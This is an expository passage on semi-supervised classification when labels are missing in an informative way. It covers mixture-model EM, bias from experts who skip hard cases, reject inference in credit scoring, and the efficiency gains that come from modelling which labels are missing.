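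Logistic regression has no finite solution on such data. A steeper curve always fits the labels better, so the estimated slope keeps growing until the software stops. The labelled-only mixture fit gives a finite but bad estimate. The average of the cases above 1 is 1.78 and the variance within each recorded class is only 0.36, so the estimated slope is about 9.9.

The likelihood that ignores the missing-label mechanism is also wrong. It gives a labelled case the density π_z f_z(x) = f(x)τ_z(x), which assumes, for example, that about one label in ten at x = 1.1 is "class 2", when the expert never writes "class 2" there. The correct density for such a labelled case is f(x) if the label is the likelier class and 0 otherwise. In the example, these labels therefore show that the boundary lies between −1 and 1 but give no further information about the slope.

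Solving the EM equations for an unlimited sample shows how much harm this does:

| Estimator | Slope with true labels | Probability at x = 0.5 | Slope with the expert's labels | Probability at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only mixture fit | 4.3 | 0.90 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression on labelled cases | 2 | 0.73 | no finite value | tends to 1 |
| Ignoring likelihood on all cases | 2 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.79 |

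The ignoring likelihood does best with the expert's labels because the unlabelled cases keep its slope estimate from becoming too steep. A slope of 9.9 would require two narrow, well-separated classes, but many cases lie in the middle.

Wrong labels need not harm estimation. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, consider an expert who picks a class at random according to the posterior probabilities, so that a case with a posterior of 0.73 gets the label "class 1" 73% of the time. Features and labels then have the same joint distribution as features and true classes, so the labels are as useful for estimation as the true classes. In a simulated sample of 500 cases, with class means of +1 and −1 on the relevant feature, 24% of such labels were wrong, more than five times the share in the previous example.

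Bias depends on whether the labels have the right proportions at each x. Errors that occur at a constant rate, regardless of how hard a case is to classify, change those proportions. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) finds that, with such errors, linear discriminant analysis, which fits normal classes with a common covariance matrix, remains worse than the best classifier even in very large samples. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines approach the best classifier in the same setting.

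Real experts presumably fall somewhere between rounding to the likelier class and drawing at random. The 2021 paper allows for experts who know the posterior probabilities only roughly. As long as their votes are right on average at each x, logistic regression on the vote counts stays consistent. If k experts vote on every case, the votes are worth

k(1 + a) / (k + a)

sets of true labels, where a is large when the experts' probabilities stay close to the true posteriors. For the votes of seven doctors on colonoscopy videos, the estimate of a was between 5 and 5.5, which makes the votes worth about 3.6 sets of true labels. This is probably optimistic, because the formula can never give a value below 1, however poor the experts are. The model does allow the experts to share a mistake about the same case, but it assumes that their errors on different cases are unrelated, even if the cases are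 similar.

Discarding the disputed cases spoils even these well-behaved votes. If k experts vote independently according to the posterior probabilities, they all choose class 1 with probability τ₁(x)^k and all choose class 2 with probability τ₂(x)^k. Among the unanimous cases, the log-odds of the label "class 1" are

log[τ₁(x)^k / τ₂(x)^k] = k × log[τ₁(x) / τ₂(x)].

Keeping only the cases on which all experts agree multiplies the log-odds of the label by the number of experts. In the example, logistic regression on the unanimous votes of seven experts would give a slope of 14 instead of 2. Keeping only unanimous human preferences can inflate a reward model's margins in the same way.

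The remedy is to use the votes only to decide which cases get a label and to take the label itself from a better source. The chance of unanimity, τ₁(x)^k + τ₂(x)^k, depends only on x, so true labels on the unanimous cases are MAR and logistic regression again gives a slope of 2. In Lyu and colleagues' colonoscopy example, a lesion has a label if all seven doctors agreed about it, but the label comes from histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Good results in this setting do not carry over to data sets whose labels are the doctors' own opinions.

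### Why reweighting the two groups fails

If the labelled cases are unrepresentative, it seems natural to change how much they count. Vrbik and McNicholas (2013), in *Fractionally-Supervised Classification*, propose to maximise

α × (log-likelihood of the labelled cases) + (1 − α) × (log-likelihood of the unlabelled cases),

with a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the labelled-only fit and at α = 0 it is ordinary clustering. At α = 0.5 it has the same maximum as the ignoring likelihood. The idea is that either group may deserve more influence in a particular application. A follow-up, *On Fractionally-Supervised Classification* (2017), deals with the choice of the weight and extends the method to classes with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

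If the labels are MCAR, each of the two parts is a valid likelihood on its own. Any α that gives some weight to the labels yields consistent estimates, and the choice affects only their precision. Under MAR, neither part is valid alone. In the artificial example, the labelled part pulls the class means out towards ±1.66, while the unlabelled part, which consists entirely of cases between −1 and 1, pulls them inwards. These errors cancel only when the parts have equal weight. The estimated slope is 2.9 with α = 0.75 and 1.5 with α = 0.25.

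Ahfock and McLachlan made this objection in 2019, pointing out that the favourable simulations for the method had used labels missing completely at random. They repeated the comparison with an expert who skips hard cases. They used the settings of Vrbik and McNicholas, which have two equally common normal classes with two features, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 3). The features are correlated only in the first class. Each of the 100 repetitions had 500 training cases. The log-odds of a missing label were −1 + 5e(x), so the expert skipped 27% of the clearest cases and 92% of those on the boundary.

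They then tested each fit on 2,000 new cases using the adjusted Rand index, which compares the predicted and true groupings and corrects for chance agreement, and the log loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the true class. The weight α = 0.5 gave the best results on average, and performance dropped markedly when α was near 0 or 1. The full likelihood, which adds a model of which cases the expert skips, did better than the weighted fits at every α.

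The simulation covers only one design, in which the models for the classes and the missing-label mechanism both have the correct form, so its results don't indicate how large the losses would be in practice. In theory, the result arises because one weight per group cannot correct a gap that depends on x. The labelled cases need more weight near the boundary and less far from it.

### Accuracy on clear cases

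A biased labelled subset also distorts the measurement of a classifier's accuracy, even if the classifier itself is perfect. The best possible rule in the artificial example chooses class 1 whenever x is positive. Its accuracy is:

| Test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled cases, \|x\| > 1 | 95.6% |
| Unlabelled cases, \|x\| < 1 | 71.5% |
| All cases | 84.1% |

A classifier tested on held-out cases from the labelled subset will show 95.6% accuracy but achieve only 84.1% in use. If the labels are the expert's judgements, the reported accuracy is 100%, because the classifier agrees with the expert on all the test cases, which are ones the expert found easy.

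Zadrozny concludes that correcting for selection matters more in evaluation than in training. Some learning methods are immune to MAR selection, but an average over all cases never is, because it depends directly on which cases are in it.

The expert's labels can also reverse a comparison between models. The correct model, with a slope of 2, and an overconfident one, with a slope of 4.3, have the same accuracy because both put the boundary at 0, but their log losses differ. With true labels on the clear cases, the average log loss is 0.16 for the correct model and 0.26 for the overconfident one, because log loss heavily penalizes the overconfident model for the few cases on the wrong side. With the expert's labels, the losses are 0.045 and 0.003. An analyst who used these labels to choose between the models would pick the wrong one, on apparently strong evidence.

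If the labels are true and MAR, the estimate can be corrected by weighting each labelled test case by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it has a label. The earlier expert, whose log-odds of skipping a case were −3 + 6e(x), labels 24% of the cases at x = 0, so each labelled case there gets a weight of about 4. At x = 2.3 the expert labels 93% of the cases, so the weight is about 1.1.

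Zadrozny illustrates the correction with charity donations. She selected low-income donors with probability 0.3 and high-income donors with probability 0.9. The selected donors' average donation was consistently too high. The weighted average centred on the true value of 15.62 but varied slightly more between samples.

Weighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. With a strict cut-off at |x| = 1, the propensity in the middle is zero, so no weight can represent the missing cases. Weights also cannot correct an expert's opinions, because they change how much each label counts, not the label itself. In both situations, checking accuracy directly requires true labels for at least some of the borderline cases.

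## What can be inferred about regions where nothing is labelled?

In some regions of the feature space, no case has any chance of being labelled. Ahfock and McLachlan mention that this can happen in medicine, where a firm diagnosis may require an invasive procedure that is unethical unless the doctor already strongly suspects the disease. Patients whose features look healthy then never get a label, so their propensity is zero. Inverse-propensity weighting cannot represent them, because their weight would be 1/0 and there are no labelled cases to weight.

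Without a model, the data give only bounds on a classifier's accuracy. In the artificial example with labels only where |x| > 1, 50% of all cases are labelled and the best classifier gets them right, 2.3% are labelled and it gets them wrong, and the other 47.7% are unlabelled. It could be right about all of the unlabelled cases or none of them, so its overall accuracy lies between 50% and 97.7%. Collecting more data under the same labelling rule never narrows this range. A mixture model can reduce it to a single number, but there are no labels in the unlabelled region to check the assumptions behind that number.

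### How unlabelled cases can determine the classes

A mixture model can only fill such a gap if it is identifiable, meaning that different sets of parameters always produce different mixture densities, unless they differ only in which class has which name. Mixtures of normal distributions have this property. So in the artificial example, enough unlabelled cases determine both means, the variance and the proportions, which in turn determine the posterior class probabilities between −1 and 1.

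Mixtures of uniform distributions lack the property. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 2. This could be an equal blend of one class spread evenly over 0 to 1 and another over 1 to 2, or a blend of 25% from a class spread over 0 to 0.5 and 75% from a class spread over 0.5 to 2. If labels exist only below 0.5 and above 1, they fit both descriptions, and no amount of such data can show which class the cases between 0.5 and 1 belong to.

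### How many labels it takes to name the classes

When the model is identifiable, the analyst needs labels only to match its components to the classes. Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied this problem in two papers from 1995 and 1996. In the first, the analyst knows both components and their proportions exactly, but not which component is which class. Without labels, the analyst has to guess, so the expected error rate is 50%. In the artificial example, one randomly chosen label lowers it to 26.7%, four labels to 17.4% and nine to 16.0%, compared with a best possible rate of 15.9%.

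In the second paper, the analyst knows the two class densities but not their proportions, and estimates the proportions from unlabelled cases. As Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, state the result, the excess error with l labelled and u unlabelled cases is

O(1/u) + exp(−Dl + o(l)), with D = −log[2√(π₁π₂) ∫ √(f₁(x)f₂(x)) dx].

The first term comes from estimating the proportions and the second from the risk of swapping the class names. The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical classes. In the artificial example D is 0.5, so each extra label reduces the second term by about 40%. Ignoring constants, 19 labels are enough to make the second term as small as the first with 10,000 unlabelled cases. After that, more labels add little unless the number of unlabelled cases also grows.

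Joel Ratsaby and Santosh Venkatesh obtained a similar result in 1995 for normally distributed classes whose means are unknown. Their bound also falls exponentially with the number of labels, but the part that depends on unlabelled cases shrinks only in proportion to d/u^(1/3), where d is the number of features.

These results assume randomly chosen labels, but naming the components does not require them. Labels on clear cases work better than random ones. A single label from the region |x| > 1 gives the wrong names with probability 4.4%, compared with 15.9% for a label on a random case. The labels can all come from one side, because with two classes, naming one component also names the other.

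With more classes, labels are needed in more regions. In the simplest setting in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018), K equally common classes do not overlap, and the analyst waits until each region contains a label. The number of labels needed grows like K log K and averages 29 for ten classes. If two or more regions can never receive a label, waiting does not help. If only one region can't, the analyst can identify its class by elimination, provided that each class has exactly one component.

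### Why unlabelled cases can raise the error rate

The argument so far holds only if each component corresponds to a class. When the model is wrong, the components that best describe the features may not correspond to the classes.

A labelled case contributes f(x)τ_z(x) to the ignoring likelihood and an unlabelled case contributes f(x). Under MAR, fitting the model to an unlimited sample therefore maximises

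E[log f(x)] + E[Pr(m = 0 | x) log τ_z(x)],

where f and τ come from the fitted model and the averages are over the true distribution. The first term measures how well the model describes the features of all cases. The second measures how well it predicts the classes, and each x counts in proportion to its propensity. Where the propensity is zero, a wrong class probability costs nothing.

If the model is correct, the true parameters maximise both terms. If it is wrong, different parameters usually maximise each term, and the first term dominates when labels are scarce. The fit then matches the density of the features more closely but makes the boundary less accurate.

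Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* that unlabelled cases can raise the error rate even where additional labelled cases would lower it. The increase comes from bias. As the unlabelled share grows, the estimates move from the parameters that fit labelled data best towards those that best describe the features alone. Unlabelled cases still make the estimates less variable, so they can help when there are very few labels and hurt when there are more.

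Fox-Roberts and Rosten (2014), in *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning*, put limits on the damage when labels are MCAR. They measure the mismatch between the model and the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the true and the fitted log density. With a share γ of labels missing, the fit minimises

(mismatch in the features) + (1 − γ) × (mismatch in the classes given the features).

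The total mismatch, which counts both parts fully, can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the quantity that the fit minimises, or 100 times if 1% of cases are labelled. Fox-Roberts and Rosten also propose a reweighting that removes the bias for any model, but it requires randomly drawn labels, so it cannot correct the bias in a region that has none.

A slightly wrong model can still be useful. Sinha and Belkin consider classes that differ from the assumed form by a small amount ε. The excess error first falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, until it is of the order of ε. After that, more unlabelled cases do not help, and reducing the error further requires more labels and a method that drops the model and learns the boundary directly. The excess error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√l. Because this second stage learns from labels alone, it cannot be carried out in a region that has none.

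### A class with one labelled cluster and one unlabelled cluster

Suppose that 3,000 cases form three clusters of 1,000, each normal with variance 1. Class B is the cluster centred at −2. Class A consists of two clusters, centred at 2 and at 10. Ten cases in each of the first two clusters have labels, and no case in the far cluster can get one. The analyst assumes one normal distribution per class, with a known variance of 1, and starts the EM algorithm from the labelled-only fit. If the labelled cases are typical of their clusters, the fit develops as follows:

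| Fit | Centre of B | Centre of A | Boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5% |
| After one round of EM | −2 | 6 | 1.9 | 15.5% |
| After two rounds | −1.0 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 30% |
| At convergence | 0 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 33% |

The first round correctly assigns the far cluster to class A. But class A has only one component, so its centre moves to 6, halfway between its two clusters. The boundary now runs through the middle of A's labelled cluster, and the next round assigns nearly half of that cluster to B. In the end, A's component covers only the far cluster and B's component covers everything else.

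The likelihood rises in every round while the classifier gets worse. Compared with the labelled-only fit, the final fit gains about 31,600 units of log-likelihood on the far cluster. It loses about 3,500 on the other two clusters because the component covering them sits between them, and about 300 more because it contradicts the ten class A labels. Estimating the variances too would not prevent this, because the same grouping would still have the higher likelihood.

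More labels in the same places would not solve the problem either. If all 2,000 cases in the first two clusters had labels, A's centre would be at 6 and the error rate would be 15.5%, still ten times that of the labelled-only fit.

This failure is easy to detect because the fitted model assigns the labelled A cases to class B. An analyst who notices this can add a third component. The three-component model describes the features perfectly and gets the first two clusters right, but it does not determine which class the far cluster belongs to. The probability that a case from the third component belongs to class A affects the likelihood only through labelled cases near 10, and there are none, so any value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

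The labelled-only fit puts the far cluster in class A only because it extrapolates. If the far cluster had belonged to class B, the features and observed labels would have been the same, but the fit's error rate would have been 35% instead of 1.5%.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál conclude that, without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed, unlabelled cases cannot guarantee that fewer labels will be needed. Mey and Loog describe a related result by Jesse Krijthe and Marco Loog for a broad group of discriminative models. Whenever such a method uses the unlabelled cases to change its classifier, the new classifier does worse on those cases than the labelled-only one under at least one assignment of classes to them.

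### Classes that have no labels at all

The far cluster might also belong to a class that nobody has recorded yet. A model that allows only the known classes has to put such cases in one of them. Miller and Browning (2003), in *A mixture model and EM-based algorithm for class discovery, robust classification*, therefore allow unlabelled cases to come from undiscovered classes. Their model treats the presence or absence of a label as data and has two types of component. Those for the known classes produce both labelled and unlabelled cases, while the others produce only unlabelled cases and so pick up clusters with no labels. Such a cluster may be a new class or a group of outliers.

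What a lack of labels shows about a region depends on how cases were chosen for labelling. In the three-cluster example, 1% of cases in each of the first two clusters have labels. If the far cluster had been labelled at the same rate, the chance of finding no label among its 1,000 cases would be only 0.004%. The far cluster must therefore differ in some way, but the difference may lie in the labelling rule rather than the class. Miller and Browning's model would treat the cluster as a possible new class, although it is in fact the second half of class A. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing why the cluster has no labels or obtaining a few labels from it.

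Sometimes the analyst knows that a class exists but has no labelled example of it. Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, study data in which some cases of class 1 have labels and all other cases, from both classes, have none. These labels are MNAR, because class 2 never gets one. If every case in class 1 has the same chance c of a label, then

Pr(m = 0 | x) = c × τ₁(x).

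An ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled cases estimates the probability that a case is labelled given x. Dividing this by c, the probability that a class 1 case is labelled, gives the posterior probability of class 1. However, c is hard to find. If the highest labelled share at any x is 20%, c could be anything from 0.2 to 1. It equals 0.2 only if cases where the labelled share is highest are certain to belong to class 1. This is often a reasonable assumption, but the data cannot confirm it.

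Ecologists face the same problem when they map where a species lives, because they often have records of where it was seen but not of where it was absent. Phillips and Dudík (2008), in *Generative and Discriminative Learning with Unknown Labeling Bias*, choose the estimate that performs best under the least favourable class proportions. This makes the estimate more cautious, but they don't have to assume the true proportions.

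### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades under the name "reject inference", which means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. According to *Reject inference in credit scoring using semi-supervised machine learning algorithms* (2020), online lenders reject over 90% of loan requests, so most requests have no repayment outcome.

Feelders (1996), in *Learning from biased data using mixture models*, tested the mixture approach on simulated applications with two features, 1,000 from good borrowers and 1,000 from bad ones. Both groups were normally distributed, each with its own covariance matrix. A bank accepted everyone whose score, computed from the two features, exceeded a cut-off. It accepted 794 applicants, of whom only 34 were bad, and rejected 1,206, of whom 240 were good.

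Feelders then hid the outcomes of the rejected applicants and compared several ways of predicting them. Unlike linear discriminant analysis, quadratic discriminant analysis allows each class its own covariance matrix.

| Method | Rejected applicants classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Calling every rejected applicant bad | 80.1% |
| Quadratic analysis of accepted applicants | 69.8% |
| Linear analysis of accepted applicants | 86.0% |
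| Normal mixture fitted to all applicants | 95.2% |
| Quadratic analysis with every outcome known | 95.4% |

The quadratic analysis of accepted applicants uses the correct type of model but does worse than classifying everyone as bad, because it learns about bad borrowers only from the 34 who looked good enough to get a loan. The mixture model also uses the features of the other 966 and recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. Of the 196 rejected applicants it classified as good, 189 were good. EM reached the same solution from two quite different starting points, including one that assumed all rejected applicants were bad.

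This is an impressive recovery for a region with no labels, but Feelders acknowledges that the example was built to show the method's benefits. The classes were in fact normal, and the bank's decision depended only on recorded features. Feelders (2000), in *Credit scoring and reject inference with mixture models*, again reports a substantial improvement in an experiment.

Real borrowers may default for several unrelated reasons, so the bad class could easily consist of more than one cluster. The lending decision may also depend on information that is not in the data. *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring* (2012) treats the outcomes of rejected applicants as usually MNAR and models the chance that an outcome is missing. On real data, its method classified better than traditional reject inference under MNAR conditions.

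Smith and Elkan (2007), in *Making generative classifiers robust to selection bias*, also drop the MAR assumption. Their "shifted mixture model" uses separate distributions for the labelled and unlabelled cases, fitted by EM. On real data sets with MNAR labels, it was more accurate than methods proven to work under MAR, but it cannot overcome every kind of labelling bias. Less can be inferred from the labels about the unlabelled cases as the two distributions are allowed to differ more freely.

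These methods are difficult to test properly because the outcomes needed to check them are missing. *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* avoids this problem by using a sample in which a lender accepted nearly every applicant. One can then hide the outcomes of applicants whom a stricter lender would have rejected, fit a model to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden outcomes. Such samples are rare, and results from an unusually generous lender may not apply to one that rejects nine applicants in ten.

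*Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring* reports the view that reliable reject inference is impossible, and that the only robust approach is to accept some applicants who would normally be rejected and see whether they repay. Feelders also mentioned this option in 1996. If the bank in the simulation accepted a random 5% of the applicants below its cut-off, it would make about 60 extra loans, of which about 48 would be bad. Every applicant would then have some chance of being labelled, and giving each of the 60 a weight of 20 would correct the estimates without any assumption about the shape of the classes.

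## Can the pattern of missing labels improve a classifier?

If an expert mostly skips the cases that are hard to classify, a missing label is a sign that a case lies near the boundary between the classes. Ahfock and McLachlan build this idea into the likelihood. Under their assumptions, a sample with missing labels can produce a better classifier than the same sample with every label present. The mathematics is sound, but most of the gain depends on a single assumption about how experts decide what to skip. (The same reasoning could apply to people who decline to choose between two chatbot answers.)

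### A model of which cases the expert skips

The log-odds of class 1 are d(x) = β₀ + β₁x, which is 2x in the artificial example. The boundary is where d(x) = 0.

Ahfock and McLachlan start from the logistic model described earlier, in which the log-odds of a missing label are α₀ + α₁e(x), with α₁ > 0. For two classes they then replace the entropy e(x) with the square of the log-odds, which makes the calculations simpler:

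ξ₀ + ξ₁d(x)², with ξ₁ < 0.

Zhou and colleagues show that the entropy near the boundary is log 2 − d²/8 plus much smaller terms, so the two versions agree there. For example, the earlier expert with α₀ = −3 and α₁ = 6 behaves near the boundary like one with ξ₀ = 1.16 and ξ₁ = −0.75. The versions differ further out. Because entropy cannot fall below 0, this expert still skips about 5% of even the clearest cases, whereas in the squared version the chance of a missing label falls to zero. Some later papers use the logarithm of the entropy, which also makes that chance fall to zero for the clearest cases.

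Let q(x) be the chance of a missing label under any of these models. The full likelihood adds one term for every case, labelled or not:

log L_full = log L_ignoring + Σ [m log q(x) + (1 − m) log(1 − q(x))].

The labels are MAR, so the likelihood that ignores the missingness mechanism gives consistent estimates. But Rubin's second condition, that the mechanism has its own separate parameters, fails because β₀ and β₁ appear in both parts of the full likelihood. Moving the classifier's boundary changes the predicted pattern of missing labels, so the observed pattern is evidence about where the boundary lies. Leaving out the mechanism's term makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

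If a doctor instead leaves low-resolution scans unlabelled, the missing labels are still MAR, but the probability that a label is missing does not depend on β₀ and β₁. The extra term then stays constant as the boundary moves, so both likelihoods give the same classifier.

The full likelihood is somewhat harder to maximise. McLachlan and Wu (2025), in *SSLfmm*, use a variant of the EM algorithm. The E-step still computes the posterior class probabilities of the unlabelled cases. The algorithm then updates the parameters of the missing-label mechanism by fitting a logistic curve to the pattern of missing labels, and finally updates the class means, variances and proportions. This last step requires a numerical search. It no longer reduces to weighted averages, because moving a class mean changes the entropy of every case and therefore the predicted probability that its label is missing.

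### How much information the gaps contain

The density of everything the analyst observes about a case splits into simple factors. For a labelled case it is

f(x) × τ_z(x) × [1 − q(x)],

and for an unlabelled case it is f(x) × q(x). After taking logarithms, each case contributes a term for its features, a term for its label if it has one, and a term for whether the label is missing. The Fisher information therefore also has three parts.

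A label's information about d(x) is τ₁(x)τ₂(x), and a case with features x keeps its label with probability 1 − q(x). The labels therefore contribute the average of [1 − q(x)]τ₁(x)τ₂(x)vvᵀ, where v = (1, x) translates information about d(x) into information about β₀ and β₁. If every label were present, they would contribute the average of τ₁(x)τ₂(x)vvᵀ. Subtracting one from the other gives, per case,

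I_full(β) = I_complete(β) − E[q(x)τ₁(x)τ₂(x)vvᵀ] + I_gaps(β).

Ahfock and McLachlan prove that this still holds when all the other parameters have to be estimated. The remaining mixture parameters appear only in the term for the features, and the remaining mechanism parameters appear only in the term for the pattern of missing labels, so each set can be eliminated separately.

O'Neill's decomposition has the first two terms, and its loss is proportional to the share of missing labels. Here the loss also depends on which cases lack labels. In the artificial example, the expert with α₀ = −3 and α₁ = 6 leaves 35% of cases unlabelled. Each missing label removes 0.17 units of information about β₀ on average, compared with 0.11 for a label chosen at random.

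The last term makes up for this. A gap indicator is a yes-or-no outcome, and its information about β₀ is its variance, q(x)[1 − q(x)], times the square of the rate at which the log-odds of a gap change with d(x). That rate is zero on the boundary, because the chance of a gap peaks there and a small shift of the boundary hardly changes it. Gap indicators are most informative at the edges of the unlabelled region, where the expert goes from mostly skipping cases to mostly labelling them. For this expert, the information peaks at 0.45, at about x = ±0.75. A label contributes at most 0.25, when the case is exactly on the boundary.

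Excess error depends only on the precision of the boundary. For equally common classes with separation Δ, the efficiency relative to a fully labelled sample is

efficiency = 1 − (4 + Δ²)E[q τ₁τ₂] + (4 + Δ²)E[q(1 − q)s²],

where s is the rate of change just described. In the squared version s = 2ξ₁d, which gives Ahfock and McLachlan's formula. In the entropy version s = −α₁dτ₁τ₂. For the artificial example and the expert who skips 35% of cases, the results are:

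| Data and method | Efficiency | Standard error of the boundary, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All labels present | 1 | 0.045 |
| 35% of labels missing completely at random | 0.68 | 0.054 |
| Expert skips 35%, ignoring likelihood | 0.51 | 0.063 |
| Expert skips 35%, full likelihood | 1.89 | 0.033 |
| All labels present, plus a record of which cases the expert would have skipped | 2.38 | 0.029 |

The missing labels lower the efficiency by 0.49, but the pattern of which labels are missing raises it by 1.38. A fully labelled sample would need to be almost twice as large to locate the boundary as precisely.

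### Why this is only an apparent paradox

A partly labelled sample can produce a better classifier than a fully labelled one because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the two contain different kinds of data. The partly labelled sample lacks some labels, but it also records which cases the expert found hard. The right upper limit is therefore a sample with every label and every gap indicator, as in the last row of the table.

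They prove that the partly labelled sample can never contain more information than this. The slope of its log-likelihood at the true parameters is the slope for the larger sample, averaged over whatever is hidden. The Fisher information is the variance of this slope, which averaging cannot increase. In the example, knowing the skipped labels would raise the efficiency from 1.89 to 2.38. An expert who can label a hard case should therefore do so, and also mark it as hard.

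The additional information comes from the expert, who in this model decides which cases to leave unlabelled by using the true posterior probabilities, which the analyst doesn't know. If a computer instead deletes labels according to a classifier it has fitted, the pattern of missing labels adds no information, because it follows from data the analyst already has.

This limits the connection with active learning that both Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues draw. An active-learning algorithm also uses its own fitted classifier to choose cases. Given the earlier data, its choice does not depend on the true boundary, so the extra term in the likelihood is constant.

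Wang and colleagues also consider a researcher with a fixed budget. Collecting the features of a case costs 1, and labelling it costs c more. With a budget of 1,000 and c = 10, the researcher can afford about 91 fully labelled cases, or about 167 cases of which half have labels. If labels are missing because an expert was uncertain, the larger sample provides features for more cases, and its missing labels are informative. However, the calculation assumes that skipped cases have no labelling cost, while a doctor usually has to look at a scan to find out that it is hard.

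### When missing labels beat complete ones

Ahfock and McLachlan calculated the efficiency for 75 combinations of class separation and expert behaviour, using the squared version of the model. The table below gives some of the results, with the share of missing labels in brackets.

| ξ₀ and ξ₁ | Separation 1 | Separation 2 | Separation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −0.1 | 0.1 (95%) | 0.5 (87%) | 1.9 (58%) |
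| 3 and −0.5 | 1.0 (89%) | 4.0 (54%) | 4.1 (23%) |
| 3 and −1 | 3.5 (80%) | 6.4 (39%) | 5.1 (15%) |
| 3 and −5 | 20.2 (47%) | 14.8 (18%) | 9.4 (6%) |
| 5 and −10 | 40.4 (46%) | 27.5 (17%) | 16.9 (6%) |

The efficiencies vary widely. In the top left corner, the expert skips nearly everything, including clear cases, so the missing labels show little about the boundary and the sample is a tenth as efficient as a fully labelled one. In the bottom row, the expert skips a narrow band of cases and labels almost all the others. With a separation of 1, the excess error is one fortieth of what it would be with every label present.

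An expert with ξ₀ = 5 and ξ₁ = −10 is implausible. This expert skips 90% of the cases whose more likely class has a posterior probability of 0.63, but only 10% of those at 0.70, and few doctors can judge probabilities that finely. An expert with ξ₀ = 3 and ξ₁ = −1 is more plausible, skipping 90% of cases at a posterior of 0.71 and 10% at 0.91. The efficiency at a separation of 2 is still 6.4 with this expert.

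The efficiencies are the same for any number of features when the classes are equally common. Ahfock and McLachlan also find that the efficiencies change little as long as each class makes up at least 20% of cases.

These results assume large samples, so Ahfock and McLachlan checked them on 1,000 simulated samples for each combination. With 500 cases per sample the agreement is close: the simulations give 38.1 where the theory predicts 40.4, and 6.3 where it predicts 6.4. With 100 cases, the full likelihood usually gains less than predicted, especially if few labels are missing. At a separation of 3 with ξ₀ = 3 and ξ₁ = −10, the theory predicts an efficiency of 12.8, but the simulation gives only about 4. In this setting a sample of 100 has only about five missing labels, which is very little data for estimating how the expert behaves.

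Lyu (2022), in *Analysis of Estimating the Bayes Rule for Gaussian Mixture Models*, varies the separation between the classes while keeping the expert's rule fixed. When the classes overlap almost completely, nearly every case is hard and the expert labels few of them, so the efficiency is below 1. As the classes separate, the efficiency peaks at moderate overlap and then falls to 1, because the expert has no hard cases left to skip. Wang and colleagues find a similar pattern in their simulations, with the largest gain when the overlap is moderate, the share of missing labels isn't too high and the expert's rule is fairly sharp.

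Lyu also simulated two normal classes with different covariance matrices, using 200 cases per sample. When 60% to 90% of labels were missing, the efficiency relative to full labels ranged from 0.21 to 1.34. A sharper rule for removing labels left 17% to 66% missing, and the efficiency ranged from 1.2 to 4.0. The full likelihood always outperformed the likelihood that ignores the pattern of missing labels, by a factor of 1.15 to 6.83. The individual values are less reliable than these ranges because Lyu measured each error rate on only 40 held-out cases, and several entries for three and four features are identical.

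The result does not depend on the classes being normal or symmetric. Zhou and colleagues study two classes with exponential distributions, one with mean 1 and the other with mean 2. The log-odds are still linear in x, with the boundary at 1.39. The overlap is severe, so even the best classifier gets 37.5% of cases wrong. Their model uses the logarithm of the entropy, with a coefficient that measures how strongly the expert avoids hard cases. A coefficient of 4 makes the odds of a gap about 21 times as high on the boundary as at a posterior of 0.9, and a coefficient of 8 makes them about 430 times as high. For each coefficient, they adjusted the intercept to keep the expected share of missing labels constant. These are the efficiencies relative to full labels in their simulations with 1,500 cases:

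| Share of labels missing | Coefficient | Ignoring likelihood | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| 30% | 0 (random gaps) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 30% | 8 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.41 | 1.79 |

The more labels are missing, the more strongly missingness must depend on difficulty before the full likelihood becomes more efficient than complete labelling. With 30% missing, the two are in theory equally efficient at a coefficient of 3.8. The likelihood that ignores the missingness pattern does not reach an efficiency of 1 in any of the 45 settings.

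Exponential classes also sometimes have no boundary between them. If the class with the smaller mean is rare enough, the other class is more likely at every value of x, so the best classifier always chooses it. With means of 1 and 2, this happens when the class with mean 1 makes up a third of cases or less.

### A better boundary without better probabilities

All these efficiencies concern the error rate, which depends only on where the log-odds are zero, so they do not apply to the slope of the log-odds, which determines how quickly the posterior probabilities approach 0 or 1.

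In the squared version, the gaps contain no information about the slope. If the analyst doubles both β₀ and β₁ and divides ξ₁ by 4, ξ₁d(x)² is unchanged, and so is the predicted chance of a gap at every x. The gaps could equally well come from a very cautious expert labelling classes that are easy to tell apart, or from a less cautious expert labelling classes that overlap a lot. Ahfock and McLachlan note that the gaps alone may not identify all the parameters, and that adding the ignoring likelihood solves the problem. The information about the slope then comes entirely from the features and the remaining labels.

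For the expert with ξ₀ = 3 and ξ₁ = −1 and a sample of 1,000 cases, the full likelihood reduces the standard error of the boundary from 0.045 with full labels to 0.018, but raises the standard error of the slope from 0.110 to 0.123. A hospital that wants only a yes-or-no classification therefore benefits, while one that uses the probabilities to rank patients for further tests might not.

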